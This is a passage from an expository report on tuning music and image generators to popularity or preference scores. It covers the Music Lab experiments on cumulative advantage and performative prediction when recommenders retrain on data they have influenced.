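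Their consistency score also needed a cap, since very high values tended to come from clips of silence or noise.

### Tuning on a model's own best clips

Another approach combines best-of-N selection with training by keeping a generator's highest-scoring outputs and training it on them. Kim and colleagues tried this with the TuneJury score and a small music generator. In each round they made 900 clips, kept the top 90, and trained the generator on only those.

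One round of tuning raised the average score from −0.26 to −0.10. With a higher learning rate, which changes the model more at each training step, the average reached +0.15, but the clips moved more than twice as far from the reference music. Further rounds at the lower rate reduced the average to −0.22 after the second round and −0.43 after the third, below the starting score, and each round moved the output further from the reference music.

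Kim and colleagues suggest that each round selects from a model that the previous round had already narrowed, and that a penalty tying the model to its original version might help. That fits the formula, but they measured the spread of clips only for best-of-N selection, so the narrowing in these rounds is an inference. In their other experiment, with scores as an input, they mixed 64 top clips, each repeated five times, into the full set of 535,000. One round of that training, followed by a short pass on the 64 clips alone, raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.52, the largest improvement in the system. They did not try a second round, so it is unclear whether mixing in the original data would have prevented the decline.

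TuneJury also helped weak generators more safely than strong ones. Kim and colleagues gradually adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts each clip to raise the clip's score. With a generator that had initially scored low, all 100 clips scored higher and the set moved closer to the reference music. With one that had initially scored better, 19 of 30 clips scored higher and the set moved further from the reference music. Similarly, in the piano experiment, the early gains came partly from repairs and the later ones from exploiting the predictor.

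### Clicks, votes and ratings

None of these music experiments used popularity as the reward. Developers use at least three kinds of reward, and the difference matters for what the output narrows towards:

- **Plays, likes and clicks** record what a public did, including the effects of fame and promotion.
- **Annotators' choices** record which of two works a person preferred when hearing or seeing both.
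- **Aesthetic ratings** record how good people found a single work on a scale.

TuneJury's score comes mostly from choices, and the piano and DPO experiments relied heavily on predicted ratings.

Tuning towards public response is best documented in advertising and marketing. In an early case, *Behavior Optimized Image Generation*, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2023) collected 168 million tweets from about 10,000 company accounts. They sampled from the most-liked tenth and the least-liked 60 per cent of each account's tweets, and the two groups averaged 5,253 likes and 3 likes. Comparing tweets within each account removes much of the effect of a brand's fame. They trained a language model to connect likes with an image's colours, tones and objects, and used its output as the reward for tuning Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

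The reward on their test set rose from 243 to 255 for the well-liked group, whereas simply training the generator on the well-liked images had lowered it to 239. On a second data set of stock photographs, the reward rose from 202 to 226. The same model supplied the reward and scored the results, so these figures do not show whether people would have liked the images more. Khurana and colleagues also reported predicted aesthetics, match to the text, and distance from real images, which changed only slightly for the well-liked group, but they reported no measure of how much the images differed from one another. They noticed that the tuned generator leaned towards the persuasion strategies of marketing photography, such as social appeal.

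Later work optimizes for clicks instead of likes. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ad text tuned with DPO to maximize expected click-through rate, and *One Size, Many Fits* (2026) describes several systems that do the same for ad images. The stated goal in both cases is the average click rate.

The clearest public account of such tuning in a deployed product describes Meta's ad tool, whose model was tuned with clicks as the reward. Advertisers still choose which of the suggested texts to run. They created 18.5 per cent more variations of their ads with the tuned model, though the ads were not necessarily more diverse.

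For music, *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* describes a system that Alibaba calls commercial-grade, trained with annotators' choices as the reward. The developers used DPO to improve the overall structure of songs. They then trained the model directly on the reward models' scores to improve fine detail, a method they say is more open to "hacking". Their evaluation compares WanSong with Suno and others on quality, accuracy of the lyrics and match to the request, but not on variety. On outside scoring models, WanSong's lead over Suno's version 5.5 is small, such as 6.17 against 5.99 out of 10 for musicality. On Alibaba's own scoring model the lead is larger, at 5.49 against 4.31. The report attributes this difference to the outside models having too little training data. Another possible explanation is that a system tuned to one company's annotators does especially well with that company's scoring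 model.

In studies so far, these rewards have not tracked popularity closely, so tuning to votes or ratings pushes music towards popularity only indirectly. Kim and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.285 between TuneJury scores and listening counts for 106,401 tracks in an open music archive. Khurana and colleagues found no significant difference in predicted aesthetics between company images with many likes and those with few.

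Tuning to the score can still push music towards particular styles. In one collection of human-made music, the average TuneJury scores of different genre, mood and instrument tags were up to about 2 points apart, with happy, folk and jazz at the top and industrial and experimental at the bottom. Under the formula, a 2-point gap multiplies the ratio of the favoured style to the other by about seven at $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. These are gaps between averages, and naming a genre in the request would prevent most of the effect, but the gaps are large enough to matter for requests that don't name one.

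### Preserving variety, and what it costs

Image researchers have measured the loss of variety more directly than music researchers. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two failures of excessive tuning, images that no longer show anything recognizable and images that all look alike. It measures the second by the average distance between pairs of images. Most of the music experiments lack such a measure.

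Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an image generator called FLUX to a score that predicts people's preferences. They wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts or lighting, and measured how much of the requested range each tuned model covered. The preference score and the coverage of art styles were:

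| | Preference score | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 |
| Tuned with a corrected score | 0.343 | 0.253 |

Models tuned with two existing reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, drew nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people, and did not produce black-and-white pictures on request. Naming a style in the prompt therefore gives less protection than the formula implies, because heavy tuning can weaken a model's ability to follow the prompt.

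Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a bias in the score, which favours smooth, glossy images even when the prompt asks for something else. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Instead of picking such words by hand, they held the generator fixed and learned a numerical adjustment to the score's representation of the prompt. They then tuned the generator to the adjusted score. The tuned generator covered more styles than the original FLUX.

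The corrected method's gain in preference score was a little under 60 per cent of Flow-GRPO's. If the rest of Flow-GRPO's gain came only from gloss, losing it did no harm. The corrected model did better than the others on most of the other quality measures and had the best win rate in a test with human judges. But if listeners really do play one style more than others, a music developer tuning to plays will lose some by using a method that keeps the other styles.

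A stronger KL penalty is simpler, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones. Chen and colleagues add that finding the right strength takes trial and error and slows down training. Image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, and *DiverseGRPO* criticizes the ordinary penalty for ignoring that the early steps matter most for variety.

*One Size, Many Fits* changes the reward. It argues that tuning to the average click rate ignores differences between groups of users, so it tunes ad images to each group's preferences separately. The goal is more clicks, but variety could be a by-product. In the example of the hundred listeners who each play only one of the four styles, a generator tuned to each group's plays would make all four styles again if the developer had grouped listeners by taste, though each listener would still hear only one.

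## How early success produces more success

Even when a predictor rates a song highly, its success depends partly on who hears it first. If those people happen to like it, its play count rises, it moves up the charts, and more people try it because of its position. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage. It is hard to observe in a real market because each song comes out only once, so nobody can check how a hit would have done with different early listeners.

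### The Music Lab experiments

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same small market several times in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by obscure bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants picked a song from a menu, listened to it, and rated it from one to five stars. They could then download it for free and pick another.

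The software randomly assigned each visitor to a "world." About a fifth went to an independent world, where the menu gave only the names of the bands and songs. The others went to one of eight social-influence worlds, where the menu also showed how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and the eight social-influence worlds developed separately. Visitors to the independent world chose songs without knowing what others had chosen, and Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of downloads there to measure its appeal.

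The experiment ran twice with different menus. The first menu showed the songs in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single list, and in the influence worlds the most downloaded songs came first.

The songs had to be unknown, so the researchers excluded bands that toured widely or had popular web pages. A college radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands that remained. According to the *Supporting Online Material*, about 14 per cent of visitors surveyed said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented. That was slightly more than said so about two of the three real bands in the same survey.

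To measure concentration, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient. If $m_i$ is song $i$'s share of all downloads and $S$ is the number of songs, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_k m_k}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one of many songs has all of them. It is 0.25 for four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of downloads, and 0.5 for four songs with 65, 25, 5 and 5 per cent.

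Their measure of unpredictability compares worlds. For each song, they took every pair of worlds, found the difference in the song's share between the two, and averaged these differences. A song with 10 per cent of downloads in one world and 4 per cent in each of two others has differences of 6, 6 and 0 points, so its unpredictability is 4 points. With $W$ worlds, the formulas for one song and for the whole market are

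$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|, \qquad U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i u_i$$

Two groups of people never choose in exactly the same way, so $U$ is above zero even without social influence. To measure this baseline, the researchers split the independent world's visitors into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), who reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results as follows:

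| | Influence worlds | Independent world |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, grid | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient, ranked list | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Unpredictability, grid | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Unpredictability, ranked list | 0.0127 | 0.004 |

The average song had one forty-eighth of the downloads, or about 2.1 per cent. With the ranked list, a song's share differed between influence worlds by about 1.3 percentage points, which is 60 per cent of the average share. Downloads were more concentrated in every influence world than in the independent world.

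One song illustrates the size of the differences. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) gives the download counts for "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky, the first song in the data file. In the eight influence worlds of the grid experiment, it got 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads. It got 44 in the independent world, which had about twice as many visitors, and this suggests that about 22 would be normal for an influence world. If visitors had ignored one another, chance would usually have kept the counts between about 13 and 31, but three of the eight are outside that range.

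Salganik and colleagues found that the songs with the most appeal rarely did badly and the ones with the least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They suggest that this is why experts fail to predict hits. If people respond to one another's choices, knowing everyone's tastes in advance is not enough to predict what will succeed.

Downloads could have been more concentrated with the ranked list because the counts were easier to notice or because the popular songs were at the top of the page, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The share of female visitors also rose from 36 per cent in the grid experiment to 74 per cent in the ranked-list experiment. This probably does not explain the difference, because downloads in the independent world were a little less concentrated in the second experiment.

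Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the ranked-list design with a different group of 2,930 participants, most of them adults, recruited by email from an earlier online study. These participants listened to about twice as many songs each as the earlier participants had, but downloaded only one in six of the songs they heard, compared with two in five in the earlier ranked-list experiment. The effects of social influence were still similar. However, the experiment had only two influence worlds, so its measure of unpredictability depended on a single comparison.

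### False download counts

Salganik and Watts also tested whether a song could become popular because people believed it already was. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, they first let a market run, then reversed the order of its download counts in two worlds. The most popular song got the count of the least popular one, the second got the count of the 47th, and so on. The count shown for "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai changed from 10 to 31. Because the menu was sorted by downloads, the songs' positions changed too. A third world kept the true counts.

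For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false counts also weakened the connection between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced total downloads.

In Salganik's data, visitors who saw the true download counts downloaded 1.44 songs each on average. Visitors who saw no counts downloaded 1.27, and visitors to the two worlds with false counts downloaded 1.09 and 1.10. Compared with showing no counts, true counts raised downloads by about 13 per cent and false ones lowered them by about 14 per cent. People used the counts to find music they liked, and found less of it when the counts were false. This suggests that cumulative advantage is not only a distortion, since a play count also contains useful information about what other people enjoyed.

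### An urn model

An urn holding one red ball and one blue ball can model the basic mechanism. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The colours represent two equally good songs, and each added ball represents a download.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability two thirds. The chance of drawing two reds is therefore $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{1}{3}$. The chance of two blues is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each color. After three draws, each of the four possible splits has probability one quarter.

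The pattern continues, so after 100 draws a split of 100 to 0 is exactly as likely as 50 to 50. In 100 coin tosses, by contrast, the number of heads is between 40 and 60 about 95 per cent of the time. The first draws matter most, because adding one ball changes the proportions far more in an urn of three balls than in an urn of a thousand. The colour drawn first ends up with the larger share three times in four.

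Real songs differ in how good they are, and people choose them for reasons other than their download counts. The model by Krumme and colleagues takes account of both. A visitor tries song $i$ with the probability

$$p_i = \frac{V_i(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_k V_k(\alpha A_k + D_k)}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of downloads so far, $A_i$ is how attractive the song's title is, and $V_i$ is how visible its position on the page is. The visitor then downloads the song with a probability $q_i$, which depends only on the song.

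The number $\alpha$ works like a stock of downloads given to songs according to their titles before the market opens. Krumme and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ of 900 best fitted the grid experiment and an $\alpha$ of 200 best fitted the ranked list. Each world ended with roughly 1,000 downloads, and the counts began to matter more than the titles after 200 downloads with the list, but only near the end with the grid.

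Suppose two songs, A and B, have equally attractive titles, each worth five downloads at the start. B is the better song, and 60 per cent of the people who hear it download it, compared with 40 per cent for A. By luck, A gets three of the first four downloads.

1. The weights are now $5+3=8$ for A and $5+1=6$ for B, so the next visitor tries A with a probability of 57 per cent.
2. The chance that the next download goes to B is $\frac{6\times0.6}{6\times0.6+8\times0.4}$, or 53 per cent. That is more than B's 43 per cent share of the weights, so B tends to catch up.
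3. Suppose instead that A's early lead puts it at the top of the page, where people are twice as likely to try it. B's chance falls to $\frac{6\times0.6}{6\times0.6+2\times8\times0.4}$, or 36 per cent, and A tends to move further ahead.

In this model the better song gains on the leader unless the leader's advantage in visibility is larger than the better song's advantage in quality. In the example A was twice as visible, while people who heard B were only 1.5 times as likely to download it. Even with equal visibility, catching up can be slow. If A led by 50 downloads to none, B would get only 12 per cent of the next downloads, although that is more than its 8 per cent share of the weights.

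### What people try and what they like

Krumme and colleagues argue that the download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they liked them. Their main statistical evidence is that a song's chance of being tried was unrelated to its chance of being downloaded once heard. But they measured this in the independent world, where participants saw no counts that could influence them.

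The download rates in Salganik's data are better evidence of whether seeing a high count makes people like a song more. In the grid experiment, visitors to the influence worlds downloaded 30.2 per cent of the songs they heard, and visitors to the independent world downloaded 29.3 per cent. With the ranked list, the figures were 40.1 and 38.8 per cent. One might expect larger differences if the effect were strong. In the 2009 group, though, the figures were 19.3 and 14.3 per cent. The counts there could have led people to better songs or made them more willing to download what they heard.

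The two steps may both matter for a single song, as with "This Upcoming Winter". In the world where it got 40 downloads, people played it 124 times, and 32 per cent of plays led to a download. In the world where it got 10, people played it 48 times, and 21 per cent did. With numbers this small, the difference in download rate could easily be due to chance.

### Whether better songs catch up

The urn with two equally good songs has no tendency to correct an early lead, but *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) argues that markets usually do when one option is better. A worse option keeps its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as large as its current share. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose the worse option on their own but, by chance, 95 per cent of the first group choose it. If later groups choose it at a rate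 halfway between 15 per cent and its current share, 55 per cent of the second group choose it. With groups of equal size, its overall share is then 75 per cent, so only 45 per cent of the third group choose it, and its lead keeps shrinking even though it influences every later group.

Van de Rijt tested this on the Music Lab data by comparing the first and second halves of each world's downloads. For each half, he measured the correlation between the ranking of songs in an influence world and their ranking in the independent world, where 1 is a perfect match. With the grid, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from an average of 0.63 to 0.78. Samples of the same size from the independent world reached only 0.79, so almost nothing was left to correct. With the ranked list, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds, from an average of 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for samples from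 the independent world. He describes the correction as close to complete, which seems right for the grid but too strong for the list.

The inverted market moved in the same direction. In 20 of the 24 pairs of swapped songs, the false counts had favoured the worse song, and its advantage shrank in all 20. The swap had put the most popular song at the bottom of the list. Among later visitors, it still got more downloads than the song it had swapped places with, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. This is consistent with the finding that false popularity became real for most songs, since a song can get more downloads than it would have had with a true count and still lose ground to a better song.

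Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough for the process to finish. He asked 5,068 people recruited online to choose between two options on seven subjects, including music, wallpaper and modern art. Without information about others' choices, between 31 and 41 per cent chose the less popular option. In the main test, he gave that option a false lead of about 93 per cent and showed participants the counts as they changed. The first hundred people chose the less popular option about half the time. By the end, the lead had reversed for all seven subjects.

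Van de Rijt also tested what happens when popularity limits what people can see. In this version, each participant saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, and if both had picked the same one, the software chose it for them. The worse option kept its lead for two of the seven subjects, and the proportion of people who got a choice kept shrinking. He concludes that when inferior works stay on top, it is usually because people cannot easily find the alternatives. Few people scroll past the first screen of a music app, so streaming may be closer to this version than to the one with a free choice.

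Experiments on working websites have found similar effects. In an earlier study that van de Rijt reanalysed, researchers gave new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter zero, one or four donations. Projects that started with four attracted about eight times as many further donations as those that started with none. But they attracted only 1.9 times as many as those that started with one, a difference that could have been due to chance. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. One artificial up-vote made later readers more likely to up-vote a comment. An artificial down-vote also led to more down-votes, but enough people responded with up-votes to cancel the effect.

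Van de Rijt and Salganik and colleagues disagree partly about what counts as unpredictable. Van de Rijt looks at the order of the songs, while Salganik and colleagues look at each song's share. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence makes shares unpredictable, but argues that in the long run the order still roughly matches people's tastes. When Krumme and colleagues ran their model of the ranked list for 100,000 listens, 40 times as long as the real experiment, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69, and unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083. Simulated listeners also found better songs, downloading 51 of every 100 they tried, up from 39. The best songs may therefore come out ahead in every world, while the size of their lead still depends on luck.

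### The effect of the ranking rule

If visibility decides whether a worse song can keep its lead, then the company that designs the page has some control over the result. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested this with ten popular science stories. Their 1,621 participants each read one story and could recommend it. The researchers compared four ways of ordering the list, with four worlds of about 100 people for each:

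| Order of the stories | Popularity shown | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of recommendations | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Quality here means the proportion of a story's readers who recommended it, which is close to the download rate $q_i$ in the urn model. This proportion did not detectably depend on the story's position or on whether readers could see its popularity.

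When the stories were ranked by popularity, each of the four worlds had a different winner. In two of them, the first story to be recommended won, even though its readers were less likely than average to recommend it. When the stories were ranked by quality and readers could still see their popularity, two stories of similar quality each won in two worlds. Outcomes were significantly more predictable than under the popularity ranking. Attention was still far more concentrated than with a random order, so ranking by quality produced more deserving winners but did not distribute attention much more equally.

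The comparison favours the quality ranking in one respect, because Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from all 16 worlds together and so used the same order in every world at any given moment. That alone would make the worlds more alike. A real platform has only one world to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that the stories people had already seen could bias its estimates. The sample was also too small to show whether the quality ranking with visible popularity is as predictable as a market with no social influence.

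### Luck in the popularity label

A developer who trains a popularity predictor has play counts from a single world, so the training labels include the effects of each song's luck and placement there. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that algorithms still use downloads and follower counts as a substitute for quality because these numbers are easy to get.

The Music Lab data give a rough idea of how much this limits prediction. A predictor that exactly matched each song's popularity in the independent world would have had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the first half of the downloads in the ranked-list worlds and 0.66 with the second half. These figures are for 48 songs and a few hundred people per world, and a larger audience would reduce the part of the error that comes from sampling noise. APEX, the predictor for AI-made songs, reached a correlation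 of 0.35 with plays, so it probably has room to improve, but its correlation might never get close to 1.

Random luck makes it hard for a model to predict how popular an individual song will be, but it does not bias the predictions toward one kind of music. If the model learns from 200,000 songs, good and bad luck mostly cancel out among songs that sound similar.

Luck does not cancel out when similar songs share it. Suppose a song becomes a hit by chance, and playlist editors then add a dozen others that sound like it. Play counts rise for the whole style, and a predictor trained on them will learn that the style is popular. A platform's placement rules and advertising budgets can also favour a style, so the predictor learns some of the effects of chance and promotion along with the public's taste.

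Even a small error of this kind can have a large effect on a generator tuned to the score. Suppose people like two styles equally and the generator makes them equally often, but one scores 0.1 higher by luck. Tuning with a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies the ratio of the lucky style to the other by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so the lucky style makes up 60 per cent of the output. At $\beta = 0.1$ it makes up 73 per cent. If the developer instead keeps the best of ten candidates, and every song in a style gets the same score, the lucky style makes up 99.9 per cent of the releases. When those releases then get most of the promotion, the predictor helps cause the popularity it predicted.

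One way developers can reduce the problem is to use ranks instead of raw counts, as Husain and Herremans did with APEX. In Music Lab, the best songs had the least predictable shares of downloads, because a lucky hit could have several times the share of an unlucky one. Their ranks were more stable, and the ranks of songs in the middle varied most. Another way is to use a rate, such as the proportion of listeners who like or save a song, which should depend less on how many people the platform sent to the song. Rates have their own bias, because the people who choose to play a heavy metal song mostly already like heavy metal.

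Social influence in Music Lab made listening more concentrated and increased the differences between worlds. This is not evidence of homogenization, because every world had the same 48 songs and nobody wrote new ones in response to the results. The differences between worlds also preserve some variety. If the eight influence worlds were eight countries with separate charts, each would have its own mixture of hits, and their combined listening would be more varied than listening in any one of them. A single worldwide chart would remove that source of variety even if every song on it sounded different.

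Salganik released the recordings and the time of every download, so researchers could study homogenization more directly by checking whether an early winner also increased downloads of the songs that sounded most like it. If it did, luck would affect the popularity of whole styles, even without playlist editors. If it did not, an early lead would make one song popular without helping the rest of its style, until musicians or a training process began to copy that song.

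## Retraining a popularity predictor on a market it has influenced

Playlist editors and ranking software that rely on a popularity score give high-scoring songs better placement, which brings those songs extra plays. The next version of the predictor then learns from those plays. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

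Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, describes the same effect on video platforms. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Predictions can also cause their own errors, as when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and drivers then crowd onto it.

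The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because a published forecast changes the economy. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both run from 0 to 1, and a curve shows the outcome that each forecast would cause. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at least once.

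### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning with a distribution map, a function that takes a predictor and returns the distribution of data that will arise once someone deploys it. Let $\theta$ stand for the predictor's adjustable numbers and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the resulting data. Write $\text{Err}(\theta', \theta)$ for the average error that a predictor with the numbers $\theta'$ makes on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Each retraining then moves from $\theta_t$ to a new predictor $\theta_{t+1}$ that satisfies

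$$\text{Err}(\theta_{t+1}, \theta_t) \le \text{Err}(\theta', \theta_t) \quad \text{for every } \theta'$$

The developer deploys a predictor, collects the data that follow, finds the predictor with the smallest average error on those data, and deploys it next.

A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on the data it influenced returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data its own use would produce. The two can differ because the test for stability compares all predictors on the data that the current one produced.

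Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for songs. Suppose that without any predictions, 60 per cent of songs with a big chorus would succeed and 40 per cent of the others would. A platform predicts rates of $50+g$ and $50-g$ per cent for the two groups and promotes songs accordingly, which raises the first group's actual rate by $0.3g$ points and lowers the second's by the same amount.

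The stable predictor satisfies $g = 10 + 0.3g$, so $g$ is about 14.3. It predicts rates of 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, which match the actual rates. The optimal predictor has $g = 25$ and predicts 75 and 25 per cent, but the actual rates are 67.5 and 32.5 per cent. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

A platform can reduce its prediction error by finding out what people like or by pushing them towards choices that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Retraining alone does not look for the optimal predictor, because the current data contain no information about what would happen under a different one. The developer can check only for stability, which is why they compare stable predictors to echo chambers.

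### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures the predictor's influence, meaning how far the data can move when $\theta$ changes by one unit. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises as the predictor moves away from its best setting, and $L$ measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If the predictor is a single number and the error is squared, $\gamma$ and $L$ are both 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, which means that raising the prediction by one play must raise the actual count by less than one.

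Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. For example, if fans abandon any style that a platform gives at least a 50 per cent chance of success and embrace any other, a predictor trained only on the latest round will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever and be wrong every time.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way around this that works no matter how strongly predictions affect outcomes. The developer uses a training method whose average error approaches that of the best single predictor in hindsight, then picks at random among all the predictors it has produced. This random mixture is stable. One such method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest round. With the contrary fans, a predictor that starts at 0 would then go to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. No fixed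 prediction would have done better on those data, but a prediction of 1/2 doesn't help someone decide which style to record.

### Hardt's stable signal

The assumption of weak influence is doubtful for a large platform. According to *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), predicted watch time directly shapes ranking and exposure on short-video platforms. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier study of search advertising in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by about 21 per cent.

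Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the influence to be strong. His example is also watch time. Let $q(x)$ be the quality of a video $x$, which does not depend on the platform, and let $f_t(x)$ be the platform's current prediction. The average watch time is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \alpha\, q(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

The term $\alpha q(x)$ is the stable signal, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the KL penalty). Training on squared error makes the new prediction equal to the average outcome, so

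$$f_{t+1} = \alpha q + \beta f_t$$

At the fixed point the prediction no longer changes, so $f = \alpha q + \beta f$, which gives

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\, q$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.7$, predictions settle at $0.2/0.3$ (about 0.67) times quality. The platform has inflated every number by the same factor, so the ranking follows quality.

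Suppose song A has quality 1 and song B has quality 0.5, but the first predictor scores A at 0 and B at 1:

| Retrainings | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The better song, A, overtakes B at the fourth retraining. Hardt remarks that even if clicks depend 90 per cent on display ranking and 10 per cent on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. With those weights ($\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$), A would overtake B at the eleventh retraining. That may be too late for a particular song, since a release can lose its chance to become popular within a few weeks. The result is more reassuring for kinds of song, because the predictor scores features, so later songs with A's features would get the corrected score.

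If $\beta$ is 1.2, predictions grow without limit. After ten retrainings they are 5.2 for A and 8.8 for B, and B stays ahead for good. Actual watch time is limited by the hours people have, but the linear formula doesn't include that limit.

Hardt's remedy is regularization, here a penalty $\delta f^2$ on large predictions. If the average outcome is $m$, the best prediction minimizes $(f-m)^2 + \delta f^2$, which gives $f = m/(1+\delta)$. The update and the fixed point become

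$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha q + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}, \qquad f = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\, q$$

Retraining now converges whenever $\beta$ is between 0 and $1+\delta$. With $\beta = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the predictions settle at 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, and A overtakes B at the seventh retraining. The order is right, but the predictions are too low, since people watch A for 1.0 and B for 0.5. Hardt also proves that if $\beta$ is positive and the same for every work, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round brings the ranking into line with quality.

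### When some works gain more from promotion

That proviso matters a great deal. Promotion might do more for a song that people leave playing in the background than for one they would have searched for anyway. If $\beta$ depends on the work, and $s(x)$ is the stable part of its outcome, the fixed point without a penalty is

$$f(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1-\beta(x)}$$

Suppose two works have the same stable part, 0.2, but $\beta$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Retraining converges, with predictions of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and $0.2/0.2 = 1.0$. The first work would need a stable part above 0.5 to rank higher, so the ranking no longer follows quality.

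A penalty narrows the gap between the two predictions. They are 0.20 and 0.29 with $\delta = 0.5$ and nearly equal with $\delta = 5$. This works in the formula because smaller predictions mean less promotion, but a platform that puts the highest-scoring work at the top of the page would promote the second work as much as before.

Hardt shows that the platform could instead measure the feedback. Suppose both predictions start at 0 and there is no penalty. Retraining moves the first work's prediction to 0.2 and then 0.3, and the second's to 0.2 and then 0.36. The second change is 0.5 times as large as the first for one work and 0.8 times as large for the other. These ratios are the two $\beta$ values, and the platform can use them to work out that both stable parts are 0.2. The method fails if tastes or the effects of promotion shift between rounds. This is a serious limit in pop music, where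 the British chart data suggested that fashions are short-lived.

Hardt's results also require every kind of work to keep appearing in the data. Deployment may change how often people see each kind, but nobody can learn the average watch time of a kind that is never shown. His main formulas assume enough data to find that average exactly. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated a recommender that learned from the choices it had influenced, and the same item's popularity varied widely from run to run. Their results look less orderly than Hardt's model, probably in part because of patchy data.

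YouTube Music's homepage ranker is in a loop of this kind, because it trains continuously on what users saw and did over the past four weeks. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Loop* that songs people have already played come to dominate the recommendations, while new releases have too little history to score well. They tested six changes for two weeks, each on millions of daily visitors.

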